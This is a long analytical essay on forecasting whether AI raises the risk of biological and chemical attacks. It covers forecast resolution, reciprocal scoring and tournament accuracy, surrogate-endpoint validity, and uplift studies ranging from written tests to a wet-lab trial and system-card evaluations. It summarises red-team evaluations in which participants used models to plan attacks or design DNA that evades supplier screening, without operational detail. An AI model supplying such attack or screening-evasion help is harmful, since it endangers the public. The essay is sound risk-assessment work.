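A forecaster who thinks AI has raised the annual risk of an attack from 0.3 to 1.5 percent should expect AI to have been necessary in 80 percent of attacks (1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points). A forecaster who thinks AI has raised the risk only from 0.3 to 0.4 percent should expect AI to have been necessary in 25 percent. Learning that the attacker had a doctorate in virology would lower both figures, and a record of the chatbot repeatedly correcting mistakes that would have made the attempt fail would raise them. The attack itself would favour the first forecaster's view by a factor of 3.75, because that forecaster thought an attack 3.75 times as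 likely. That evidence has some value, but two reasonable people could read the same case file and still disagree about whether the question should resolve "yes".

Attack statistics are unlikely to settle the question either. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* counts 353 chemical incidents worldwide, with a peak of 32 in 2016 and only three to five a year by 2020–2021. The count varied this much before ChatGPT existed, so if it rose back to 15 a year, nobody could safely attribute the increase to AI.

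Investigators might not know that some biological attacks had happened. *From pandemics to preparedness* warns of covert attacks in which engineered viruses cause deaths that look natural.

A question writer could borrow the XPT's method for laboratory escapes and let a panel settle the question as a fraction, such as 0.7 of an AI-enabled attack. Forecasters would then get a score, but it would partly measure how well they had guessed the panel's opinions, because the panel's members would bring their own differing estimates, such as 80 and 25 percent. The usual alternative is to annul a question that nobody can resolve fairly. According to Bosse and colleagues, Metaculus has historically annulled about 8 percent of its questions, most of which concern much simpler matters than this one.

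### A good warning can look like a false alarm

Forecasters may also lose credit because people acted on their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert in the same survey put the annual risk of a large epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

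Suppose forecasters warn of a 1.25 percent annual risk, and companies and governments respond with these safeguards. If the experts are right, the chance of ten years without an attack is then 96 percent. It would have been 88 percent without the safeguards, and nearly 100 percent if the danger had been imaginary. Ten years without an attack therefore can't show whether the safeguards worked, and at the end of them anyone who dismissed the danger will have a better score than the people who warned of it.

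Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock write that it would be "poor form to celebrate anticipating an avertable train-wreck". They too would ask for separate forecasts with and without a policy, assuming that it took effect immediately and nothing else changed. This at least makes clear what each forecast assumes about policy. The XPT asked only for overall estimates, so a forecaster could have given a low number because they thought attacks were difficult or because they expected governments to prevent them. Williams suggests that future tournaments ask about risk under different policies, but only one policy can happen, and nobody will be able to score the forecasts for the others.

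### Today's probability can still guide a decision

People can still use a forecast before the question resolves. Righetti estimates that the annual risk of an epidemic from a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and Righetti values the increase at about $100 billion. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.6 percent and 8,000 deaths.

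It could take centuries of observation to tell whether 1.0 or 0.6 percent was closer, but a government may not need to know. The safeguard in the earlier example cost $5 billion a year and removed two thirds of the risk. If each death is valued as Righetti's figures imply, the safeguard would prevent about $78 billion of expected damage a year on Righetti's estimate and $44 billion on the reviewers', far more than it costs in both cases. At the bottom of the reviewers' 90 percent range, 550 expected deaths a year, it would prevent only about $3 billion and wouldn't be worth buying. Forecasters can therefore be very uncertain about the risk and still give useful advice, as long as most of their plausible estimates lead to the same choice. The lack of feedback is a much more serious problem when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point.

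The answer to an attack-resolved question also has some value after the first attack. In the safeguard example, the government began with a 20 percent probability that the dangerous AI capability existed. An attack would raise this to 56 percent, above the 37.5 percent at which the safeguard pays for itself. The government would then install it and gain an expected $1.4 billion in each later year. Since the chance of an attack in any one year is 0.54 percent, the prospect of learning this way is worth about $8 million for each later year of protection, compared with $1 billion a year for the perfect capability indicator.

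If the first attack is small, investigators might also learn how the attacker got hold of materials and which defences failed. They would have little chance to use such lessons if the first attack caused a pandemic.

### Lowering the severity threshold

A question writer could try to get more feedback by counting smaller attacks. At the XPT's thresholds of 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, forecasters had almost no precedents. Williams reports that most of them counted only past events that would have resolved the question "yes", which gave a base rate of zero for everything except state attacks that killed at least 1,000 people.

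Smaller attacks are much more common, but the count depends on which events a source includes. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 and notes that records of such attacks often include hoaxes and threats. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* uses a broader database of events involving violent non-state actors.

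| Source | Period | Weapon | Events | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From pandemics to preparedness* | 1970–2019 | Biological | 33 | 0.7 |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | 1972–2014 | Biological | 42 | 1.0 |
| *A Descriptive Analysis* | 1990–2020 | Biological | 123 | 4.0 |
| *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism* | 1970–2021 | Chemical | 353 | 6.8 |
| *A Descriptive Analysis* | 1990–2020 | Chemical | 434 | 14.0 |

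If biological attacks happen independently at a steady rate, the lowest database count implies a 48 percent chance of at least one in a given year, and the highest implies 98 percent. If a question doesn't specify the database, the choice of database could change the answer more than AI is likely to.

With a fixed database, a large effect would show up quickly. If one forecaster expected one small biological attack a year and another expected five, an observer could probably choose between them within a year or two. But if the second forecaster expected only 20 percent more attacks than the first, the observer would need about 160 years. Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the number of recorded chemical attacks varies far more from year to year than it would at a steady rate.

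Faster feedback would be useful only if small attacks helped to predict large ones. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* finds that deaths and injuries from terrorism worldwide since 1968 follow a power law, meaning that the frequency of events falls steadily as their size increases, and concludes that there is "no fundamental difference between small and large events". *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* puts the exponent at about 2. With that exponent, attacks that are at least ten times as severe happen about a tenth as often, so a good count of small attacks would also give the frequency of large ones.

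This rule gives a strange result for biological attacks. Only one of the 42 incidents, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, killed anyone, and it killed five people. One such attack in 43 years implies an attack with 100,000 deaths about once in 860,000 years. Righetti's estimate for a lone attacker causing an epidemic is roughly 1,300 times higher.

One fatal attack is far too little data for a serious estimate, but there is also good reason to expect a gap. The power law mostly describes attacks with bombs and guns, which harm people near the attacker. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person either. Righetti is concerned with viruses that do, so the number of deaths would depend mainly on how well the virus spread after its release. Forecasters would learn little about that even from many poisonings with ricin, a toxin.

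Other evidence points to differences between weapons. *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* finds a separate power law for each type of weapon. In *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020*, explosives were used 18 times as often as chemical weapons, but the three attacks with the most casualties were all chemical. The worst was Aum Shinrikyo's release of the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, which injured 5,500 people. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) uses models of individual weapon types to estimate the chance of an attack as large as that of 11 September 2001. It recommends "strong caution" in treating such historical estimates as future risks.

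A better way to lower the threshold would be to keep the type of weapon but drop the requirement that the attack succeed. Righetti estimates that about 20 percent of lone attacks with an engineered virus would grow into an epidemic, so a question that counted every deliberate release would resolve "yes" about five times as often as one that required an epidemic. To choose between Righetti's estimates with and without the AI coaching, an observer would need about 68 years without a release, instead of 350 without an epidemic. That is still too slow to be much help, but the first release would have an 80 percent chance of not causing an epidemic, which could give governments a warning before a worse one. However, a virus that infected three people and died out might never be noticed. Foiled plots could provide evidence even earlier.

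### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) contains the main proposal for replacing the missing feedback. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate. They pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. They can make these payments within days, even if the question is about the year 2100.

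A forecaster who expects the other team to look carefully for the truth should do the same, because that is the best way to predict its answer. But this works only if people expect one another to make an effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all write zero. Once everyone has settled on one of these answers, nobody can gain by changing theirs alone.

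Karger and colleagues show that one participant who always works hard can remove the lazy solutions, if the others know that such a person is taking part and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. The second condition is hard to meet here. Both biorisk experts and superforecasters worked hard in the XPT, but they still disagreed after months of discussion. The seven experts gave a median probability of 1.01 percent that pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100, about 84 times the 77 superforecasters' median of 0.012 percent.

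Private information is another difficulty, because a forecaster who knows something that the other team doesn't will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5 percent. In biosecurity, the most important information may be classified or too dangerous to share, so a larger team wouldn't solve the problem.

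#### What the tests found

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the control group could win them by lottery.

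On the main measure, the median participant was about as accurate in the reciprocal group (−0.52) as in the group with ordinary accuracy prizes (−0.53), where lower scores are better. Both groups did better than the control group (−0.34). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03). So prizes improve forecasts, and prizes for predicting other people's forecasts work nearly as well as prizes for predicting events.

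However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the reciprocal group was trying to match people who had a direct reason to be accurate and would know the results within weeks. On an attack question, both teams would be trying to match people in the same position as themselves. The experiment also included no event as rare as a biological attack.

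The second test was closer to a real policy problem. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how 13 policies or policy combinations would change the number. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies in a very similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. Both put a three-week stay-at-home order near the top, although several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The tournament's version was stricter than many real ones, which may explain part of the difference.

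The forecasters greatly underestimated total deaths. Their median was 280,000 for 2020, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Two teams that read the same news and epidemiological models can easily make the same mistake, and reciprocal scoring will reward them for it. The COVID-19 error was obvious within months, but a similar error about biological attacks could go undetected for generations.

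Most of the forecasters seem to have answered honestly. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, but that the difference was small.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams "is no guarantee of truth". They expect reciprocal scoring to slow the loss of accuracy over longer periods, because people who know they will soon be scored should think more carefully. This is plausible but untested over the decades that matter here. They propose pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one and checking both against events as they happen. Until someone has done this for rare disasters, reciprocal scoring is best seen as a way to make people work hard on a question. An official who has to act now should still want that effort.

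### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust?

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including biological weapons, energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the long-run risks. If the more accurate forecasters had tended to agree about the distant future, decision-makers could have given their long-range views more weight.

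The superforecasters and the experts were also about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended existing trends. The institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always answers "no" to such questions will do well until one of the events happens.

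Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. This is a reason to use a group's forecast over any one person's, but it doesn't help much when two groups disagree by a factor of 84. The medians may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, though they did not beat the trends.

The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because with only 38 questions, luck affects each person's score enough that it would hide a modest relationship between skill and beliefs about risk. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses a mathematical model to show that even 100 questions may not be enough to identify the best forecasters. Even a clear correlation would have shown only what accurate short-run forecasters believed about the long run. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)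 describes extending track records to long-range questions as an open problem.

According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, XPT participants with better reciprocal scores, who predicted other people's views more accurately, tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. They may have had better judgement in general. But people whose own estimates are unusually high may also overestimate what others think, in which case the pattern would not be evidence about the risk.

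The forecasts of AI progress bear more directly on AI uplift. Superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7 percent to the progress that AI went on to make on four benchmarks, while experts gave 24.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought only 2.3 percent likely. Four closely related results cannot show which group is right about biological attacks. But a forecast of AI-assisted attacks depends partly on how fast AI improves, so anyone using the superforecasters' lower estimates should check whether those estimates assume slower AI progress than has already occurred.

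The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and will provide a better test of forecasts made five to eight years ahead, including those about AI development and international health emergencies. If there has been no major biological attack by then, the forecasters who gave the lowest numbers will again score best on the questions about attacks.

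## How well tests and laboratory trials predict attack capability

Proxies such as exam answers, written plans and harmless laboratory work help a decision-maker only if they indicate what people could do in a real attack. Medical researchers have faced the same problem with proxies for decades, and one of their mistakes caused deaths.

### What a valid substitute must do

Researchers may have to follow thousands of patients for years to learn whether a drug prevents deaths. They often save time by measuring a surrogate endpoint, a result such as blood pressure or tumour size that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

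In the 1980s, doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, and the drugs reduced the extra beats, so the treatment seemed sensible. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it also saved lives, comparing the drugs with a placebo only in patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment. Although encainide and flecainide reduced the extra beats, they more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

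A surrogate can correlate well with an outcome and still mislead anyone who uses it to judge a treatment. Extra heartbeats predicted death, but the drugs used to suppress them could also cause fatal heart rhythms, and counting extra beats didn't reveal that danger.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter standard. Call the treatment Z, the surrogate S and the true outcome T. Statisticians usually state Prentice's criteria as four conditions:

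- The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
- The treatment affects the true outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
- The surrogate predicts the true outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
- For anyone who knows the surrogate, the treatment adds no further information about the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The heart drugs did not meet the last condition. A patient whose heartbeat was regular because of the drug was in more danger than one whose heartbeat was regular without it.

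For AI uplift, Z is access to AI, S is a test score and T is the ability to carry out an attack. Evaluators can check only whether AI changes the score, because checking the other three conditions requires observing attack capability. There is also good reason to doubt the last condition. A novice who copies the right answers from a chatbot may score as well as a virologist but is unlikely to do as well in a laboratory.

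A proxy can be useful to a decision-maker without meeting Prentice's standard. In the earlier safeguard example, an indicator that was wrong one time in five was still worth $0.32 billion a year. But the government in that example knew the indicator's error rate. Nobody knows the error rate of a real proxy, because there are no confirmed cases of AI-enabled attack capability to check it against.

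Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking proxies against similar tasks first. They would score tasks on several dimensions and calculate how similar any two are. Their example of a passing mark is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning that the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in results it was not fitted to. This is a low threshold. An R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and if both sets of scores followed bell curves, a participant would rank in the same half on both tasks only two thirds of the time.

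### Written tasks

The proxies furthest from an attack are tasks that people complete on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of such tasks. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, using AI for some tasks and only the internet for others. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long computing task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

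AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, so the uplift ratio U, the ratio of the two accuracy rates, is about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

The gain was larger on the Virology Capabilities Test. Test-takers must pick every true statement from a list, so a partly correct answer earns nothing on the main measure. Novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet alone and 27.7 percent with AI, a U of 5.4. Expert virologists without AI scored 22.2 percent.

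That comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time. The novices' virology scores come from the group of ten, so they depend heavily on a few people, even if each answered many questions. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored 32.5 percent and the novices with AI scored 25.3 percent.

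In one of the eight sets, AI made no clear difference. Novices scored 58.2 percent without it and 53.4 percent with it on a long virology design task. Zhang and colleagues had accidentally left out part of the instructions. They had also given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this left little for AI to help with. If they are right, uplift depends as much on a person's other resources as on the model, and an attacker who had already found the right paper would gain less from a chatbot than one who had not.

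AI models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent, almost twice the score of novices with AI. The novices therefore left much of the available help unused, and people with more practice might have gained more.

Novices with AI were also overconfident. When they said they were 100 percent confident, they were right about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for novices without AI. A mistake that loses one mark on a test can spoil weeks of work in a laboratory.

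### Attack plans

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest studies of plans for a whole attack. Staff at Amazon and consultants at Nemesys Insights tested a model before its release with 527 participants who had some relevant education but no expertise.

The participants worked on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Each received the profile of a fictional attacker with a fixed budget and a target. Some planned with only the internet, some used the model from the start, and some made a plan with the internet on one day and revised it with the model on another. The researchers could therefore measure whether the model helped people create a plan and whether it helped them improve one.

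Four to six experts rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. Technical experts judged the science, and specialists in terrorism and crime judged the practical side. Uplift counted as material only if the model improved the same measure by at least 10 percent of the scale in both comparisons. Both improvements also had to remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

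| Domain | Share rated as expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

Each chance of delivery is the lower of two averages of the experts' estimates, one technical and one practical, for plans made with the model. The researchers compared these chances with the success rate of known real-world attempts, and only the radiological plans passed. Efforts to tie a proxy to actual attacks are rare, but this one links the experts' guesses to past attempts, and nobody carried out the plans to check those guesses.

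The chemical results show why the quality of a model's advice is a poor proxy for uplift. More than two thirds of the ratings put the instruction at expert level, but the plans did not improve enough to count as material uplift. An evaluator who looked only at the advice would have rated the chemical and radiological risks equal.

A finding of no material uplift also does not rule out a smaller effect, because the rule was strict. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a more lenient approach. They argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, and they warn that strict corrections can hide real risks.

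The better approach depends on how likely the dangerous capability was to begin with. In the safeguard example, that chance was 20 percent, and false alarms did more damage than missed cases. The two errors would do equal damage at 37.5 percent, and above that Vaccaro and colleagues would be right. The same results could therefore justify different rules for biological and radiological risks, or for an old model and a new one.

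### Laboratory work

In the eight-week randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, run by the research organisation Active Site, 153 novices did the work themselves, though on a smaller part of the chain. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences, but none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Each had 39 four-hour sessions. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

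The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing the three core tasks out of five. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

This result surprised many people. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without it. Forecasters had expected a smaller but still large gap. Learning the results brought their estimates of biological risk closer together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

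AI may have helped with parts of the work. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. But it did not choose the correct materials more often than the internet group, partly because the models frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents.

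After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86 percent chance of any positive effect. This analysis draws more information from the data than the main comparison does, but the researchers did not plan it in advance, so it is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a finding of modest uplift.

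They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. A few people who got further would therefore raise the AI group's figures at many steps at once.

### Why the results diverge

| Task | Without AI | With AI | U |
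|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| All written and computing tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% | just over 17% | 3.4 |
| Keeping cells alive (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| Three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so better models cannot explain the higher scores on the written tasks. Some of the gap could be due to chance. If 5 percent of people succeed without AI, Zhang and colleagues' range of odds ratios corresponds to a U between about 2.4 and 5.3. The range for the core laboratory tasks goes up to 2.6, so the two overlap slightly.

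The studies more likely measured different skills. A participant who needs to judge whether cells look healthy, or keep them free of contamination, may learn more from watching someone do it than from reading a description. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any AI model. The internet group was therefore a strong comparison, because AI had to add something that videos did not provide.

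Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and recognise when the advice is mistaken. A model can therefore score highly on a troubleshooting test without helping a novice who doesn't know what to ask.

Another possible explanation is that participants used the models poorly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can help diagnose problems from photographs. However, people who used AI more or uploaded more images were not clearly more successful at keeping cells alive. More use of the same kind might therefore not have helped much, though better training in how to use the models could have.

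People's impressions don't reliably show which explanation is right. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the internet group, who didn't have AI, became more convinced that it would have helped. An evaluator who interviewed only the internet group would have expected large uplift.

### What the null result cannot exclude

With only nine successes among 153 people, the trial could easily have missed an effect that matters. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. At the upper limit of 2.62, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent. But Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and the trial's results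 make an effect that large unlikely on these tasks.

In the safeguard example, suppose a dangerous capability would triple the odds of success in such a trial, and a harmless model would produce a false alarm 5 percent of the time. A null result would then lower the probability that the capability exists from 20 percent to about 7 percent. If the capability only doubled the odds, a null result would lower the probability to about 14 percent.

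Before the result was known, the trial would have been worth about $0.61 billion a year to the government in the first case and $0.24 billion in the second. All of this value comes from the chance of a positive result, because the government would have gone without the safeguard if there had been no trial. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the trial's actual cost at $1.9 million in an account written by a member of the trial team. Even if the example exaggerates the stakes a hundredfold, the trial would still have been worth more than it cost, provided that laboratory success is evidence of attack capability.

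That last condition is hard to check, and the trial's design could bias the result in either direction. The researchers provided equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and set separate tasks that participants did not have to combine into a complete project. Success was therefore easier in the trial than it would be in the real world. But AI could also help with the parts that the trial left out, such as finding equipment or planning a project, in which case the trial would understate AI's effect.

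The fixed period creates a similar problem, because a determined attacker could keep trying for years and would not have to stop studying after a four-hour session. With more time, more people in the AI group might have finished, since they tended to get further through the procedures, but the internet group might also have caught up. An eight-week trial cannot distinguish help that only saves time from help that lets people do something they would never have managed without it.

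The use of a harmless virus is the hardest limitation to remove. A dangerous virus could need different methods, and the worker would have to avoid infection. More trials with the harmless virus would narrow the statistical interval but would not test whether the result applies to dangerous ones.

The result is also old by AI standards. METR notes that four new frontier models appeared during the trial, and the paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Four people had spent more than a year preparing and running the trial. A benchmark can score each new model within days, so the trial gives the least lead time, although it is the proxy closest to real work.

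METR proposes combining the two, with laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores still predict how much a model helps people, and benchmarks alone for the models released in between. Vaccaro and colleagues would go further and fit a regression that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores. This is a good idea, but the regression needs many comparable trials, and the laboratory studies before Active Site's had ten participants or fewer. METR accepts that its plan works only if companies can tighten a model's safeguards after release. The plan would therefore not work for models whose files are already public, since nobody can recall them.

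### Evidence from the newest models

Models have improved a great deal on tests since the trial. The leading model scored 43.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test when the test appeared in 2025, according to a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 58 percent in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document about the model's abilities and risks. The average expert scores about 22 percent.

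The test no longer helps much in comparing new models. On an updated version, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 59 percent and its Opus 5 scored 55 percent, but Opus 5 led 59 to 56 percent on the old version. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. In 2024, a government would have learned something useful by asking whether AI would beat virologists on this test, but it would learn almost nothing by asking about the next few percentage points.

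Anthropic has also lost confidence in a test that asks models to design DNA that suppliers' screening might miss. It is increasingly concerned that the scores are not "meaningful proxies" for whether the designs would work in biology, and it plans to stop reporting them. The automatic grader can reject valid approaches and accept some that would fail, so both high and low scores are hard to interpret.

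Tests with people have had more mixed results. Biology experts who used Mythos 5.1 to develop attack scenarios gave it a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third expert rated it zero. With so few reviewers, one person's experience can change the overall impression.

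In a separate exercise, five biologists each worked with a specialist in using AI. Each pair had to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell which teams included an expert in plant disease, which suggests that AI can make up for much of a scientist's missing specialist knowledge, at least on paper. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise had no group without AI to check this. The laboratory trial is a reason to be wary of such impressions.

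Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes similar results from Anthropic's system card for the model it released in November. In an exercise involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

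The models had therefore become much faster at producing research plans, but the plans were still not very practical. Mowshowitz agrees that the latest improvement is probably not enough to cross Anthropic's next danger threshold, but doubts that this kind of test will reveal a sudden jump before it happens.

### Do proxies overstate or understate the danger?

The sceptical case was strongest at the end of 2024. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) reviewed the early evidence and concluded that existing language models posed no immediate biological risk. It noted that a small classroom study had prompted concern about chatbots without comparing them to the internet. RAND researchers later made that comparison with 45 participants and OpenAI with 100, and neither found a statistically significant improvement from AI.

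Peppin and colleagues also argued that getting information is only an early step in carrying out an attack. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and they cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They therefore wanted researchers to study all the steps instead of treating a model's biological knowledge as a measure of risk.

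Later evidence weakens the first part of this case. Zhang and colleagues found a large effect on written tasks, so it is no longer true that studies find no significant advantage over the internet. The laboratory trial supports the second part because, as Peppin and colleagues would have predicted, a large gain in knowledge did not produce a detectable gain in completed work. Their argument never ruled out uplift from future models, and the early null results were weak evidence even about the models of the time. A small study that finds no significant difference does not show that the effect is negligible. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that researchers who want to claim this should test whether the effect falls within limits they set in advance.

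People who think the tests and trials understate the danger usually start with the choice of participants. A novice may be unable to use good advice that a trained biologist could apply immediately. Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university training in biology to gain more than complete novices in some cases, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Anthropic's testers similarly saw that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its mistakes more often.

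AI can add more risk through a group with a smaller U. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the share of 100,000 novices who could make a dangerous virus from 0.01 to 0.03 percent, and the share of 5,000 trained biologists from 10 to 15 percent. U is 3 for the novices and 1.5 for the biologists, but AI has added only 20 capable novices, compared with 250 capable biologists. A trial that recruited only novices would measure the larger U and miss most of the new risk.

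Trained biologists may be less likely to want to attack anyone, or easier for the authorities to watch, but proxies measure neither. They also provide little evidence about well-organised groups, which can pool skills and share equipment. Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same series, that a version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is the company's judgement, and no published randomised laboratory trial of such groups supports or contradicts it.

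There is also a dispute about how much practical skill matters. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis, published after the Active Site trial, which argues that people have exaggerated the difficulty of learning laboratory skills and that current models can accurately guide someone through making a live human virus. But accurate guidance doesn't show that people can carry it out. The mid-2025 models also gave good step-by-step instructions for some tasks, and most of the people who received them did not finish the core sequence.

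Both sides could therefore be right about different people. For novices working alone, written tests have so far overstated what AI lets them do in a laboratory. For people who already have laboratory skills, a written test of the knowledge they lack may be a much better guide to what AI lets them do, because missing knowledge is more likely to be what holds them back. A trial could check this by giving trained biologists an unfamiliar but harmless project, with and without AI. METR wants researchers to begin piloting studies of experts now, but expects these studies to be substantially harder than the novice trial. Experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and projects closer to a real threat need more careful oversight.

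## How forecasters translate an indicator into attack risk

Test scores and laboratory success rates show what people can do with AI, but an official deciding on a safeguard needs the probability of an attack. Someone has to estimate that probability from the test and laboratory results.

Researchers can ask forecasters for a single conditional forecast, such as the probability of an attack if AI reaches a certain score. Forecasters can then draw on knowledge they would struggle to put into a formula, but nobody else can see which part of their reasoning produced the number. Alternatively, researchers can divide the path from skill to harm into stages, estimate each one and multiply the results. This method exposes every assumption to criticism, but an error at any stage carries through to the answer.

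### A survey about AI capabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, which was then the largest study of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. More than half had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 percent had a doctorate.

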